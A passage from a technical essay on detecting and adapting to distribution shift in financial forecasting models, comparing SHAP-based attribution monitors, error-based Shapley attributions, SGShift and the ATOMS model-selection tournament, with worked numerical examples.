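The AUC also does not measure how far the forecasts moved. If the slope's coefficient were 0.002 instead of 0.20, the inversion would lower the average forecast by only 0.004 percentage points, but the AUC would still be about 0.92. An analyst therefore needs the size of the SHAP values as well as the AUC.

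### Tests on synthetic and census data

The detector's best results come from synthetic data in which only the correlation between features changes. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 observations of two independent standard normal features and trained boosted decision trees to predict their product plus noise. They then drew new data in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no change in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

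The test on individual features could not detect the shift, because neither feature's own distribution had changed. But the correlation also raises the average product from 0 to 0.2, so monitoring the predictions can detect the shift too.

In another test, Mougan and colleagues raised an irrelevant third feature by one standard deviation. The input test flagged the change, while the predictions and SHAP values showed no difference.

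They then compared the detector with seven other monitors in two larger experiments. The first used synthetic data in which the correlation between two features rose in steps from 0 to 1. The second used US census income data. Mougan and colleagues trained models on one ethnic group and mixed a growing share of people from another group into the new data. For each monitor, they calculated the correlation between its reading and the size of the shift. A value near 1 means the reading rose steadily as the shift grew.

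| Monitor | Synthetic data, boosted trees | Census data, logistic regression | Census data, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on SHAP values (the detector) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on features | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on features | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
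| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Estimated uncertainty of the model | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

(The Wasserstein distance is the average distance by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other.)

The detector is the only monitor that scores at least 0.98 in all three columns, but its lead over the input monitors comes entirely from the synthetic test, which changes only a correlation. On the census data, the simple test on features did just as well, within the margin of error. The weak result of the classifier on features may also reflect the type of classifier used. If it was a logistic regression like the detector's, it could not have separated two samples with identical means, whereas a non-linear classifier could have.

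In a third experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on Californians surveyed in 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied the detector to several states in 2018. California in 2018 was the closest to the original data, and Puerto Rico was the furthest. To find the features responsible, they refitted the detector on 1,000 resamples from each place and measured how far its coefficients had moved. For Puerto Rico, the coefficient on place of birth moved the most, by 0.81, compared with only 0.014 for California.

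This is the strongest evidence that the detector can locate a change, since place of birth could plausibly explain why a Californian model would treat Puerto Ricans differently. But markets change over time, and in this experiment the passage of time alone produced the smallest shift. The four years studied were also years of economic expansion.

The detector's output depends on the model as well as the data. In the census experiment with a new group, decision trees one or two levels deep showed no explanation shift. Across 42 combinations of forecasting model and classifier, the AUC for the same shift ranged from 0.52 to 0.625, so a threshold that suits one combination may not suit another. None of these experiments measured how well the monitors tracked the model's loss of accuracy.

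Market data would also be a harder test than census data, because census respondents are separate people, while all stocks in a given month share one yield-curve slope. Ten thousand stock-months may therefore contain only a few dozen independent values of the slope, and a random split puts copies of the same value in both halves.

### Two features that swap ranges

Mougan and colleagues use a simple example to show that attributions can change while the distribution of predictions does not. In the training data, the features x₁ and x₂ are independent, with x₁ uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ uniform between 1 and 2. The outcome is their sum plus noise, and the model has correctly learned f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the new data, the two features swap ranges.

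With the training averages of 0.5 and 1.5 as the reference, the SHAP values are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3, most often near 2 | 1 to 3, most often near 2 |

Swapping the two features' ranges leaves the distribution of their sum unchanged, so monitoring the predictions does not detect the change. Either feature's SHAP values separate old data from new perfectly, giving the detector an AUC of 1. The 2023 preprint describes the predictions as uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, and the 2025 journal version as uniformly distributed between 1 and 3. Both are wrong, because the sum of two independent uniform variables of equal width has a triangular distribution, here between 1 and 3 with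 a peak at 2, but the error does not affect the argument.

An input monitor would also catch the swap, since each feature's old and new ranges do not overlap. An attribution monitor that tracks only normalised importance or rankings would miss it, because importance rises from 0.25 to 1.00 for both features and each one's share stays at 50%.

The obvious objection is that the detector has given its strongest possible alarm when nothing is wrong with the model. New outcomes are still x₁ + x₂ plus noise, so the model is as accurate as before and retraining could not improve it.

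A defender can answer that the model is now operating entirely outside the range of its training data, where it could easily have failed. Boosted trees, used instead of the linear model, would have failed because they treat every x₁ above 1 and every x₂ below 1 as if it were about 1. They would predict about 2 for every new observation and explain almost none of the variation in outcomes, so the alarm would have been justified. But the detector's AUC would be close to 1 with either model, so it does not distinguish a model that still works from one that has become useless.

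Mougan and colleagues have become more cautious over time. In their 2022 workshop paper, they concluded that explanation shift could be a better indicator of declining predictive performance than shifts in inputs or predictions. Their 2023 preprint states that the method cannot predict a loss of accuracy without outcomes and cannot detect concept shift, which in its pure form leaves a frozen model's attributions unchanged. The 2025 journal version cites proofs that no method can reliably estimate accuracy on new data without outcomes or assumptions about the shift. It claims only that the detector helps engineers understand how changed data interact with a trained model.

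The range swap supports that narrower claim. The detector shows that the model now produces its forecasts differently, which the predictions alone do not reveal. Someone still has to judge whether the change is harmful, and the classifier's coefficients are at least a place to start.

### Explaining a change in the predictions

Other methods start from a visible change in the forecasts and work back to its causes. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the make-up of the population. It applies the Shapley formula to conditional probabilities, such as the share of unemployed borrowers who have high debts, instead of to single features.

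Suppose a lender uses a small decision tree that gives employed borrowers a default probability of 5%. For unemployed borrowers, it gives 60% if they have high debts and 20% otherwise. Before a recession, 10% of applicants are unemployed and half of these have high debts, so the average prediction is 8.5%. In the recession, 20% are unemployed but only a quarter of these have high debts, so the average prediction is 10%.

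The method splits the 1.5-point increase by changing one probability at a time. Raising unemployment before the debt share falls moves the average from 8.5% to 12%, and raising it afterward moves the average from 7.5% to 10%. Unemployment's contribution is the mean of these two effects (3.5 and 2.5 points), or +3 points. The lower debt share's contribution, calculated the same way, is −1.5 points. A lender who looked only at the average would have missed that these two changes partly offset each other.

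ShapShift can fully explain a change in a single tree's average prediction, because that average depends only on how many people reach each final branch. For a model made of many trees, ShapShift analyses each tree separately, picks the one that accounts for most of the change, and reports the remainder as unexplained. For other models, such as neural networks, it builds a substitute tree. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 pairs of US states and years in five census datasets. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model.

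They also compared the attributions with the results of reweighting the data to change one probability at a time. For neural networks, the median correlation was 0.998, versus 0.875 and 0.755 for two adapted methods that match old observations to new ones. These figures concern only the predictions, not their accuracy, so the breakdown in the example is equally exact whether the average forecast of 10% is right or wrong.

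Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that it is unclear when a change in attributions signals an actual decline in accuracy, so they estimate the decline itself. Their method matches each new observation to a similar old one and assumes that both have the same outcome. It then replaces the old features with the new ones in different combinations, calculates the model's error each time, and divides the increase in error among the features with the Shapley formula.

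The method did well when Decker and colleagues tested it on images they had damaged with noise, fog, scratches and similar effects. They measured how closely each method's attributions correlated with the accuracy regained by undoing the damage in part of the image. Across four datasets and eight kinds of damage, their method's average correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. A simple comparison of SHAP values before and after the damage scored between −0.01 and 0.12 on three of the datasets, and at most 0.32 on the fourth. So at least for images, the features whose attributions change most are mostly not the ones that cause the errors.

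The estimate assigns old outcomes to matching new data, which assumes that the outcomes haven't changed. Decker and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities of matched observations differ by at most ε, the estimated error is off by at most 2ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumption suits camera images better than markets. A scratched lens doesn't turn a 4 into a 9, so the old outcome remains correct. When the yield curve inverts, however, the outlook for returns may change, and a good model should change its forecast. The method could count that correct response as an error.

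### Amazon's monitor of importance rankings

Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and running models from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes a monitor of attribution drift. It compares the ranking of features by importance in live data with their ranking in the training data. The score is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure originally for search results, as AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains:

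NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ is the feature in position i of the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a(f) is the importance of feature f in the training data. The logarithm gives less weight to positions further down the ranking. The score is 1 if the order is unchanged, and the monitor raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90.

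AWS's example is a college admissions model. In training, the feature importances are 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In live data, they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses the order. The score's numerator is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2, or about 0.72, and its denominator is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2, or about 1.04. Dividing the two gives a score of 0.69, well below the threshold.

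The rule is easy to compute and explain, but it uses the live data only to rank the features. In the earlier two-feature model, the slope's importance was 0.40 and momentum's was 0.25. If the slope's importance fell to 0.26, the order would not change and the score would stay at 1. In the month when it fell to 0.10, momentum moved into first place and the score was 0.901, so even a complete reversal of that model's ranking would not trigger an alert. This insensitivity helps explain why the ranking monitor did poorly in Mougan and colleagues' experiments, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.81.

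AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor, which runs these checks, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. According to AWS's *Model Explainability*, AWS has also closed SageMaker Clarify, which computes the attributions, to new customers. AWS has given no technical reason for the closures, so they are not evidence that the method failed.

AWS recommends a set of open-source tools as the replacement. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* lists attribution drift among the new tools' functions, but the detailed instructions there cover only data quality, model quality and bias. One of the sample systems alerts by default when more than 30% of the features have drifted. This alert tracks changes in the inputs rather than in the attributions. Customers who want to keep tracking attributions can compute them with the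 open SHAP library, which Clarify is built on and which AWS's *Clarify availability change* includes among the replacements.

### Finding past months with similar changes

Analysts might also use changes in feature importance to find earlier months in which the model's reliance on its features changed in the same way. What happened after those months might be a guide to the present. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a search for US stocks to give a language model historical context for its written explanations of forecasts.

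Their forecasting model uses boosted trees to predict each stock's return next month from 30 features based on prices and trading. They trained it on data from 1995 to 2009 and left it unchanged through 2023. For each month, they calculated every feature's normalised importance and its change from the month before. The changes over several months form a path. They then searched for the past paths closest to the current one, excluding any that overlapped with it or whose outcome was not yet known.

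Ten non-experts with an interest in investing each rated explanations of two forecasts, with and without the historical cases. The average rating was 3.16 out of 5 without the cases and 3.62 with them. With so few raters, and standard deviations above 1 on every question, this is weak evidence that readers found the cases helpful. It does not show that the cases were informative.

A stricter test compared the average market return that followed the retrieved months with the return that followed the current month. Kim and colleagues tried nine combinations of path length and number of past cases. The best combination, five cases with six-month paths, had an average error of 3.996 percentage points, compared with 3.997 for a search based on changes in the stocks' features, without the model, and 4.040 for a random choice of past months. Across all nine combinations, the search by importance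 beat the random choice in only five, and a simple forecast from recent returns beat the search by importance in six. Kim and colleagues therefore do not claim that their search is better than the alternatives.

The test covered only market returns. Each retrieved month also comes with a record of how well the model ranked stocks at the time. Kim and colleagues did not report testing whether that record predicts how well the model will rank stocks now, which is closer to what a forecaster needs to know.

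## The case for watching errors instead

The SHAP formula uses the model and its features but not the outcomes, so an analyst can compute attributions on the day of a forecast. For the same reason, attributions can miss a regime change, which is the main objection to relying on them. If the change alters the relation between features and outcome but not the features themselves, the attributions of a model that isn't retrained stay the same however wrong its forecasts become. Critics therefore prefer to monitor the model's errors and to use Shapley values only to divide those errors among the features.

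### Why attributions miss a pure concept shift

The SHAP formula combines values of v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in S are known:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, define v(S) using only a given function f and the distribution of the features, P(x). In a frozen model, f is fixed. If P(x) also stays the same, v(S) does not change for any x, so the same feature values receive the same SHAP values. New observations also come from the same P(x), so the distribution of SHAP values stays the same. This also holds for software that ignores correlations between features, because it too averages f over feature values.

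In that case, no statistic calculated from the SHAP values, such as feature importance, a ranking or the AUC of the explanation-shift detector, can reveal the change. A monitor that uses these statistics and has a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time whether or not the relation has reversed.

A model with one feature shows how large the damage can be. Suppose x has mean zero and variance σ², ε is independent noise, and a regime change reverses the effect of x:

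before: y = 2x + ε

after: y = −2x + ε

The frozen model has learned f(x) = 2x, so the SHAP value of x is 2x in both regimes. If x is normally distributed with σ = 1, its importance is 1.60 both before and after the change. The error, however, goes from ε to −4x + ε, which raises the expected squared error by 16σ².

When the features and their relation to outcomes change together, attributions respond only to the change in the features, which may be large while the relation barely moves, or small while the relation changes a lot. This limits attribution monitoring even if, as a defender could argue, pure concept shift is rare in markets because crises usually change the features too. Some features, such as momentum, are also calculated from past returns. If momentum stops working, the new returns enter next month's values and eventually change P(x), but by then the analyst has those returns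 and could have measured the error directly. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, cite evidence that concept shift is the main source of lost accuracy across many real datasets.

### Retraining and response curves

A retrained model's attributions do depend on outcomes, because retraining fits the model to them. But feature importance averages the absolute values of the attributions, so a coefficient of +2 gives the same importance as one of −2. An analyst who compares a model fitted entirely before the change with one fitted entirely after it will find an importance of 1.60 for both.

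With a rolling window, importance does move while the window spans the regime change. If the analyst refits the one-feature model every month on the last 60 months, the fitted coefficient is, ignoring estimation noise, a weighted average of +2 and −2. The weights depend on how much of the window falls after the change.

| Months since the change | Coefficient | Importance | Squared error above the noise |
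|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 1.60 | 16 |
| 15 | +1 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 45 | −1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 60 | −2 | 1.60 | 0 |

Feature importance reaches its low after 30 months, when three quarters of the extra error has already disappeared. It is also the same at 15 and 45 months, although the extra error is nine times larger at 15 months.

Tracking the sign of the effect solves this problem. To do this with SHAP, the analyst has to relate SHAP values to feature values. For example, at x = 1, the SHAP value goes from +2 to −2. Averaging the signed SHAP values hides this change, because the average is zero in both regimes. A response curve, or partial dependence profile, also shows the change in sign. It plots the model's average prediction as the analyst sets one feature to a series of values and leaves the others as they are. *iPDP* (2023) applies such curves to models that learn from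 every new observation. Concept shift usually changes the shape of the curve, whereas covariate shift changes the range of feature values it covers. Both methods work only if the updated model follows the data closely.

Dar and Cavus (2024), in *From XAI to MLOps*, use response curves to detect drift. Their method, Profile Drift Detection, selects the model's most important feature and draws its curve on test data and again on each new batch. It compares the two curves' heights, their slopes and whether they rise and fall in the same places. If all three differences exceed their thresholds, the analyst adds the new batch to the training data and refits the model.

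Until an alarm sounds, however, both curves come from the same model and only the feature values differ, so the invariance argument applies here too. In a linear model, the slope of the curve is the coefficient, which new data cannot change until the model is refit. On one artificial dataset, the curves of a logistic regression overlapped almost perfectly. Dar and Cavus took this as a sign that the relation between features and outcome was stable, but the curves would also have overlapped if that relation had reversed.

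Dar and Cavus's method did poorly on Hyperplane, another artificial data stream. When they divided the stream into 30 batches, the method raised no alarm for the logistic regression, and average accuracy was 52%, close to chance. Six detectors that compare predictions with outcomes achieved between 75% and 83%. Dar and Cavus had made their method less sensitive for this model by setting the thresholds five times higher. But it also did poorly with models whose thresholds they hadn't raised. Decision trees scored 49% after a single alarm, and random forests scored 51% after none. The worst error-based detector scored 69% with trees and 63% with forests.

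The choice of detector mattered much less on some of the other datasets. On the dataset with overlapping curves, every method scored between 82% and 85%. One error-based detector triggered a refit after nearly every batch, which is almost the same as retraining on a schedule.

The method would work if the analyst fitted a second model to the new period and compared the two models' response curves. But fitting that model requires outcomes from the new period, so the curves would not reveal the change any earlier than errors do. Their remaining advantage is that they show how the relation changed.

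### Dividing the error among the features

If outcomes are needed anyway, the analyst can apply the Shapley formula to the error. This means replacing the expected prediction in v(S) with the model's loss, such as the squared error, when it uses only the features in S.

In the sign-flip example, the model without x always predicts zero, and its expected squared error is 4σ² plus the noise variance. The expected squared error of the model with x is the noise variance before the change and 16σ² plus the noise variance after it. The contribution of x to the loss therefore goes from −4σ² to +12σ². Some software averages the loss over possible values of x instead of taking the loss of the average prediction, which gives −8σ² and +8σ². The sign changes under either convention, while the ordinary SHAP values stay the same.

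Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, tested this idea on hospital records. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long a procedure would take. They trained it on the first year of a four-year dataset of 147,000 procedures, treated the next three years as live use, and tracked each feature's contribution to the loss.

Two thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error did not visibly change, presumably because few procedures took place in those rooms, but the loss contribution of the room 6 feature jumped at once. Early in the simulated live period, the error due to the general anaesthesia feature also spiked, and the researchers traced this to a temporary misconfiguration of the records system that nobody had known about.

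Their last example is concept shift. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the error at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually raised it. This happened because the length of a treatment for the disorder changed as the hospital's technology and staff changed. The patients' records could have looked the same throughout, so a monitor that didn't use outcomes might have missed the shift.

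Lundberg and colleagues chose these three examples and do not report how often the other features would have raised false alarms. A hospital also knows the length of a procedure the same day, and each procedure adds a largely separate observation, but neither is true of one-year default forecasts in a recession.

*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) develops the performance-based Shapley value for economic forecasts. This measure divides the out-of-sample loss of a whole series of retrained models among the features, so that their shares add up exactly to that loss. The paper also proposes a score for how well the ranking of features by these shares agrees with their ranking by importance in the training data, and it applies both measures to forecasts of US inflation. A low score would mean that the models rely most on features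 that do little for out-of-sample accuracy.

Overfitting is one reason to expect such disagreement. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), another study of inflation, points out that a feature can seem important because the model has learned noise in its sample. Its remedy is to compute importance on the out-of-sample forecasts instead of the training data. This shows which features the model relies on when it forecasts, but we need to compare the forecasts with outcomes to tell whether relying on those features makes them more accurate.

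*TempShap* (2026) divides the error more finely, among the values of each feature at each past date. It could show, for example, that last month's return improved a forecast while the return from a year ago made it worse. A positive attribution means an input reduced the error. The method is explicitly retrospective because it needs the realised outcome.

The same division works for whole forecasting methods. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) applies it to a forecast that averages three methods, over four and a half years in Germany and Spain. The three contributed about equally to accuracy in the first part of the German data, but in 2023 one of them accounted for more than 75% of the total in both countries. An equal split in one period is therefore a poor guide to how much each method will contribute in the next.

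### From forecast errors to portfolio returns

An investor cares more about what forecasts earn than about their squared error. In *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) therefore divide a portfolio's performance among the model's features. Every month from 1973 to 2021, they fitted boosted trees to the previous 13 years of data on 207 company characteristics. The portfolio bought the stocks the model placed in the top fifth for the next month and sold short those it placed in the bottom fifth. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market.

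To explain the difference of 1.33, they sorted the characteristics into 20 groups and added the groups to the model one at a time in random order. For groups not yet added, they used values from the training data and averaged the forecasts over those values. At each step they rebuilt the portfolio for every month and recalculated the Sharpe ratio. A group's contribution is the average change in the Sharpe ratio when that group is added, starting from the market portfolio.

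| Group | Annual return (points) | Annual volatility (points) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | +4.82 | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Earnings | +2.50 | −0.29 | +0.20 |
| Seasonal momentum | +1.58 | −0.85 | +0.16 |
| Momentum | +4.50 | +2.34 | +0.15 |
| Ownership | −0.96 | −0.32 | −0.06 |

Momentum added almost twice as much return as earnings did, but it also added so much volatility that it contributed less to the Sharpe ratio. Ordinary feature importance does not show this difference, because it measures only how far a feature moves the forecasts.

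The risk and momentum groups usually helped the portfolio up to 2002 but often hurt it afterwards, while the earnings, seasonal momentum and investment groups helped fairly consistently. Refitting the model every month did not stop it from using risk and momentum characteristics in ways that lost money.

The evidence for this change is weaker than it looks. A Sharpe ratio estimated from the 19 years after 2002 has a standard error of about 0.23, which is larger than the full-period contribution of every group except risk. Estimates from shorter rolling windows have even larger standard errors. The standard error of a contribution may be smaller, because the portfolios it compares hold many of the same stocks, but a few negative readings can still be due to chance.

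The contributions also depend on the model and the method used to calculate them. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained the same algorithm on the same characteristics to predict the size of returns instead of the fifth in which a stock would land, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.71. They also tried a less computationally demanding way of measuring contributions, which breaks the link between one group and the forecasts while leaving the others in place, and often got substantially different results. Finding that momentum hurt this portfolio therefore does not show that momentum stopped predicting returns.

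### Finding what changed

A feature's share of the error does not show whether the feature's distribution changed or its relation to the outcome did. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) address this by dividing the change in error among the distributions that generate the data. They calculate what the error would be if only some of those distributions had changed, and then apply the Shapley formula.

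Suppose that in the sign-flip example the variance of x also rises from 1 to 4. If only the variance changes, the model remains correct and the extra error is zero. If only the relation changes, the extra error is 16. If both change, the larger variance quadruples that error to 64. Averaging each change's contribution over the two possible orders assigns 24 to the covariate shift and 40 to the concept shift.

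The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show why with a model that predicts y as a multiple of x. The error grows by the same amount whether x causes y and the mean of x rises, or y causes x and the mean of y rises, but the correct explanations differ. An analyst who models trading volume and volatility, each of which can affect the other, would have to choose a graph before getting an answer. The method also assumes that new values stay within the range of the old ones. It reweights old observations to resemble new ones, so it has no similar observations to reweight when a crisis produces unprecedented values.

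Lyu and colleagues avoid the causal graph by assuming that a few features explain most of the change. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model and adds a correction:

new forecast = old forecast + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₚxₚ

The method sets the δ's to minimise the error in the new period plus a penalty on their total absolute size, which pushes most of them to zero. In the sign-flip example it would estimate a δ close to −4, which both identifies the feature and corrects the forecast. Another version limits false discoveries by using knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations but no link to the outcome. It selects a feature only if it does clearly better than its copy.

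They tested SGShift on three medical datasets after altering the effect of randomly chosen features. One alternative was to train separate models on the old and new data and rank the features by how much their Shapley values differed. The scores below are AUCs, here the probability that a method ranks an altered feature above an unaltered one. The scores come from the more realistic tests, in which the fitted model and the model that generated the outcomes were of different types.

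| Dataset | Features altered | Difference in Shapley values | SGShift | SGShift with knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | Few | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Diabetes readmission | Most | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisation | Few | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisation | Most | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Hospital expenses | Few | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Hospital expenses | Most | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

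Comparing Shapley values works better than guessing, which would score 0.50, because retraining uses the outcomes. The knockoff version does clearly better than guessing in every row, while the basic version does slightly worse than guessing in one.

On the original data, which had natural shifts, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost accuracy with corrections to less than a third of the features. Reweighting the data to undo covariate shift recovered at most 15%. The COVID-19 dataset is the closest to a regime change, since it compares patients before and after the Omicron variant arrived. For every type of model, the largest correction reduced the weight on respiratory failure, which fits other evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less. However, restoring accuracy with a small correction does not prove that only a few relations changed, and Lyu and colleagues do not claim it does.

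With 100 new observations, the knockoff version found over half of the altered features in the hospital expenses data, and with 500 it found over 85%. These detection rates will not carry over to stock returns. In the hardest test, the signal was as strong as the noise, while a monthly R² of 0.5% means a signal about 200 times weaker. A hundred stocks in one month also share market shocks, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred patients.

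### How long errors take to judge

Every kind of change that harms a model affects its errors, but so do some harmless changes. When volatility doubles in the earlier example, squared error rises about fourfold even though the forecasts are as good as before, so an alarm based on the level of squared error would give a false warning.

The remedy is to subtract the model's squared error from that of a benchmark forecast, such as zero. This difference averages 0.08 in both regimes. The out-of-sample R² is less suitable because it divides this difference by the benchmark's squared error, and so falls when volatility rises. The benchmark also needs watching, because if a crisis makes the historical average a worse forecast, an unchanged model compared with it can appear to improve.

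It also helps to separate errors in calibration from errors in discrimination. Calibration is whether forecasts are at the right level, and discrimination is whether they are higher when outcomes are higher. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) developed tests for each in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*. In survey forecasts of inflation, they found that discrimination can differ significantly between forecasters even when overall accuracy does not. A model that has lost only its calibration may only need its forecasts rescaled, but one that has lost its discrimination needs new coefficients or features.

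Neither step removes the noise in returns. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4% and the model has an R² of 0.5%, the monthly difference in squared error averages 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the model's relation reverses completely, the average falls to −0.24. Detecting that drop at two standard errors takes about 200 months, or nearly 17 years. In the turbulent regime, where the noise is twice as large, it takes 800 months.

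A model of many stocks needs less time. Analysts often score such a model each month by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the returns that followed. Suppose this correlation averages 0.03 and varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.10. The t-statistic after n independent months is on average

t = 0.03 / (0.10 / √n)

which reaches 2 after about 44 months. Even then, the analyst has only an even chance of seeing a value above 2, and an 80% chance takes about 87 months.

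The same formula gives the time needed to detect a decline, if the old average is known. A fall in correlation from 0.03 to zero takes 44 months to detect, a reversal to −0.03 takes 11, and a fall by half takes 178. The recession of 2007–09, the longest in the United States since the Second World War, lasted 18 months. Monitoring monthly errors could therefore have revealed a reversal before the recession ended, but probably not a complete loss of skill. Volatility forecasts are much easier to judge, because volatility is far more predictable than returns and new data arrive daily.

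Dividing the error among the features shortens the wait when the effect of one feature among many reverses. If 20 independent features contribute equally to the forecasts and one reverses, the change becomes detectable about 20 times sooner in that feature's share of the error than in the total, because the other 19 add much less noise to the share. This is consistent with the hospital test, where swapping two room labels did not show up in the overall error. But for the single index with an R² of 0.5%, the wait would still be 4,000 months, down from 80,000. Watching 20 shares at once also requires a stricter threshold, and raising it from two standard errors to three more than doubles the wait.

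## The case for adapting without a diagnosis

An analyst who only wants better forecasts may not need to know what changed. Every month, the analyst can train several models on several training windows, check which one has predicted best lately, and use it until the next month. The analyst then doesn't have to decide whether a bad run came from concept shift, unfamiliar feature values or mere volatility. This method also selects a model to use, which an alarm alone would not provide.

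### How much old data to keep

In 2007, Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied how much data a forecaster should keep from before a structural break, an abrupt change in how features relate to the outcome. According to Capponi and colleagues, they found that the best window balances the bias from older data against the noise of estimating from newer data alone.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average monthly return of an index whose returns have a standard deviation of 4%. Twelve months ago the true average fell by one percentage point. If the analyst uses those twelve months and v months from before the break, the expected squared error of the estimate is

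(v / (v + 12))² + 16 / (v + 12)

The first term is the bias and the second is the noise. The error is 1.33 with no older data and falls to a minimum of 0.89 with 24 months of it. Even an unlimited amount of older data gives an error of 1.00, which is better than discarding everything from before the break.

Even an analyst who knows the exact date of the break should therefore keep some outdated data. How much to keep depends partly on the time since the break. In this example, it is best to keep the entire history for the first eight months, but after three years only about ten months of the outdated data are worth keeping. The amount also depends on the size of the break, which is hard to estimate soon afterwards.

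Later studies chose the window by minimising estimated losses, or averaged forecasts from several windows. According to Capponi and colleagues, these studies typically assume a linear model and a simple pattern of change, such as a single break. Their procedure requires neither assumption and chooses the type of model together with the window.

### How ATOMS chooses a model

The procedure's name, ATOMS, stands for Adaptive Tournament Model Selection. In the test on 17 US industry portfolios, it works as follows each month:

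1. The analyst randomly assigns 80% of each past month's trading days to training and 20% to validation, which leaves about four validation days a month.
2. The analyst trains the candidates. These are random forests and three kinds of linear regression that penalise large coefficients, each with several settings. Every version is trained on the last month, the last 4, 16, 64 and 256 months, and the whole record.
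3. To compare two candidates, the procedure takes the difference between their squared errors on each validation day and averages it over a look-back window chosen for that pair.
4. The candidates then enter a tournament. The procedure draws one at random and compares it with all the others. Those that beat it go on to the next round, and if none does, it wins.
5. The winner makes the forecasts for the coming month.

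Because of the tournament, the expected number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of candidates, not to its square.

The third step contains the main idea. A short look-back has few validation days, so its average is noisy. A long one may include months in which the other model was better for reasons that no longer apply. The procedure estimates the noise from the variation in the daily differences. To estimate the error from stale data, it compares the average over each look-back with the averages over all shorter ones. It subtracts any difference that noise could produce and counts the rest as evidence that the gap between the models has changed.

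Here is an invented comparison between a random forest and a ridge regression. The gap is the forest's error minus the ridge regression's, in arbitrary units, so a positive gap means the ridge regression had the lower error.

| Look-back | Average gap | Cost of scarce data | Cost of stale data | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +3.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 4 months | +2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
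| 16 months | +1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 64 months | −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The 64-month average differs from the 16-month average by 3.5. Noise could explain 1.5 of this (0.5 plus 1.0), and the remaining 2.0 is attributed to stale data. The 16-month look-back has the lowest total, so the procedure selects the ridge regression. With a 64-month look-back, it would have selected the forest.

The procedure works with differences, so much of the extra error in a turbulent month cancels out, as it does when a forecast is compared with a benchmark.

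Capponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the procedure's winner has an excess error of at most a constant multiple of the sum of two terms. The first is the excess error of the best candidate. The second is the lowest combined error from stale and scarce data that any look-back could have achieved, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates. The analyst therefore does nearly as well as someone who chose the look-back with hindsight.

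The word "nearly" covers an unknown constant, and the proof assumes that periods are independent, as the paper's error bound does. The guarantee is also weakest when the regime changes. Even the shortest look-back ends last month, so if the regime changes this month, every look-back predates the change and the guarantee allows for the full error it causes.

Validation in this test is also easier than forecasting. The validation days are scattered among the training days of the same months, so a candidate's score partly reflects how well it fills in missing days rather than how well it predicts the next month. This may lead the procedure to choose the wrong candidate, but it does not bias the results reported below, which come from months the models had not seen.

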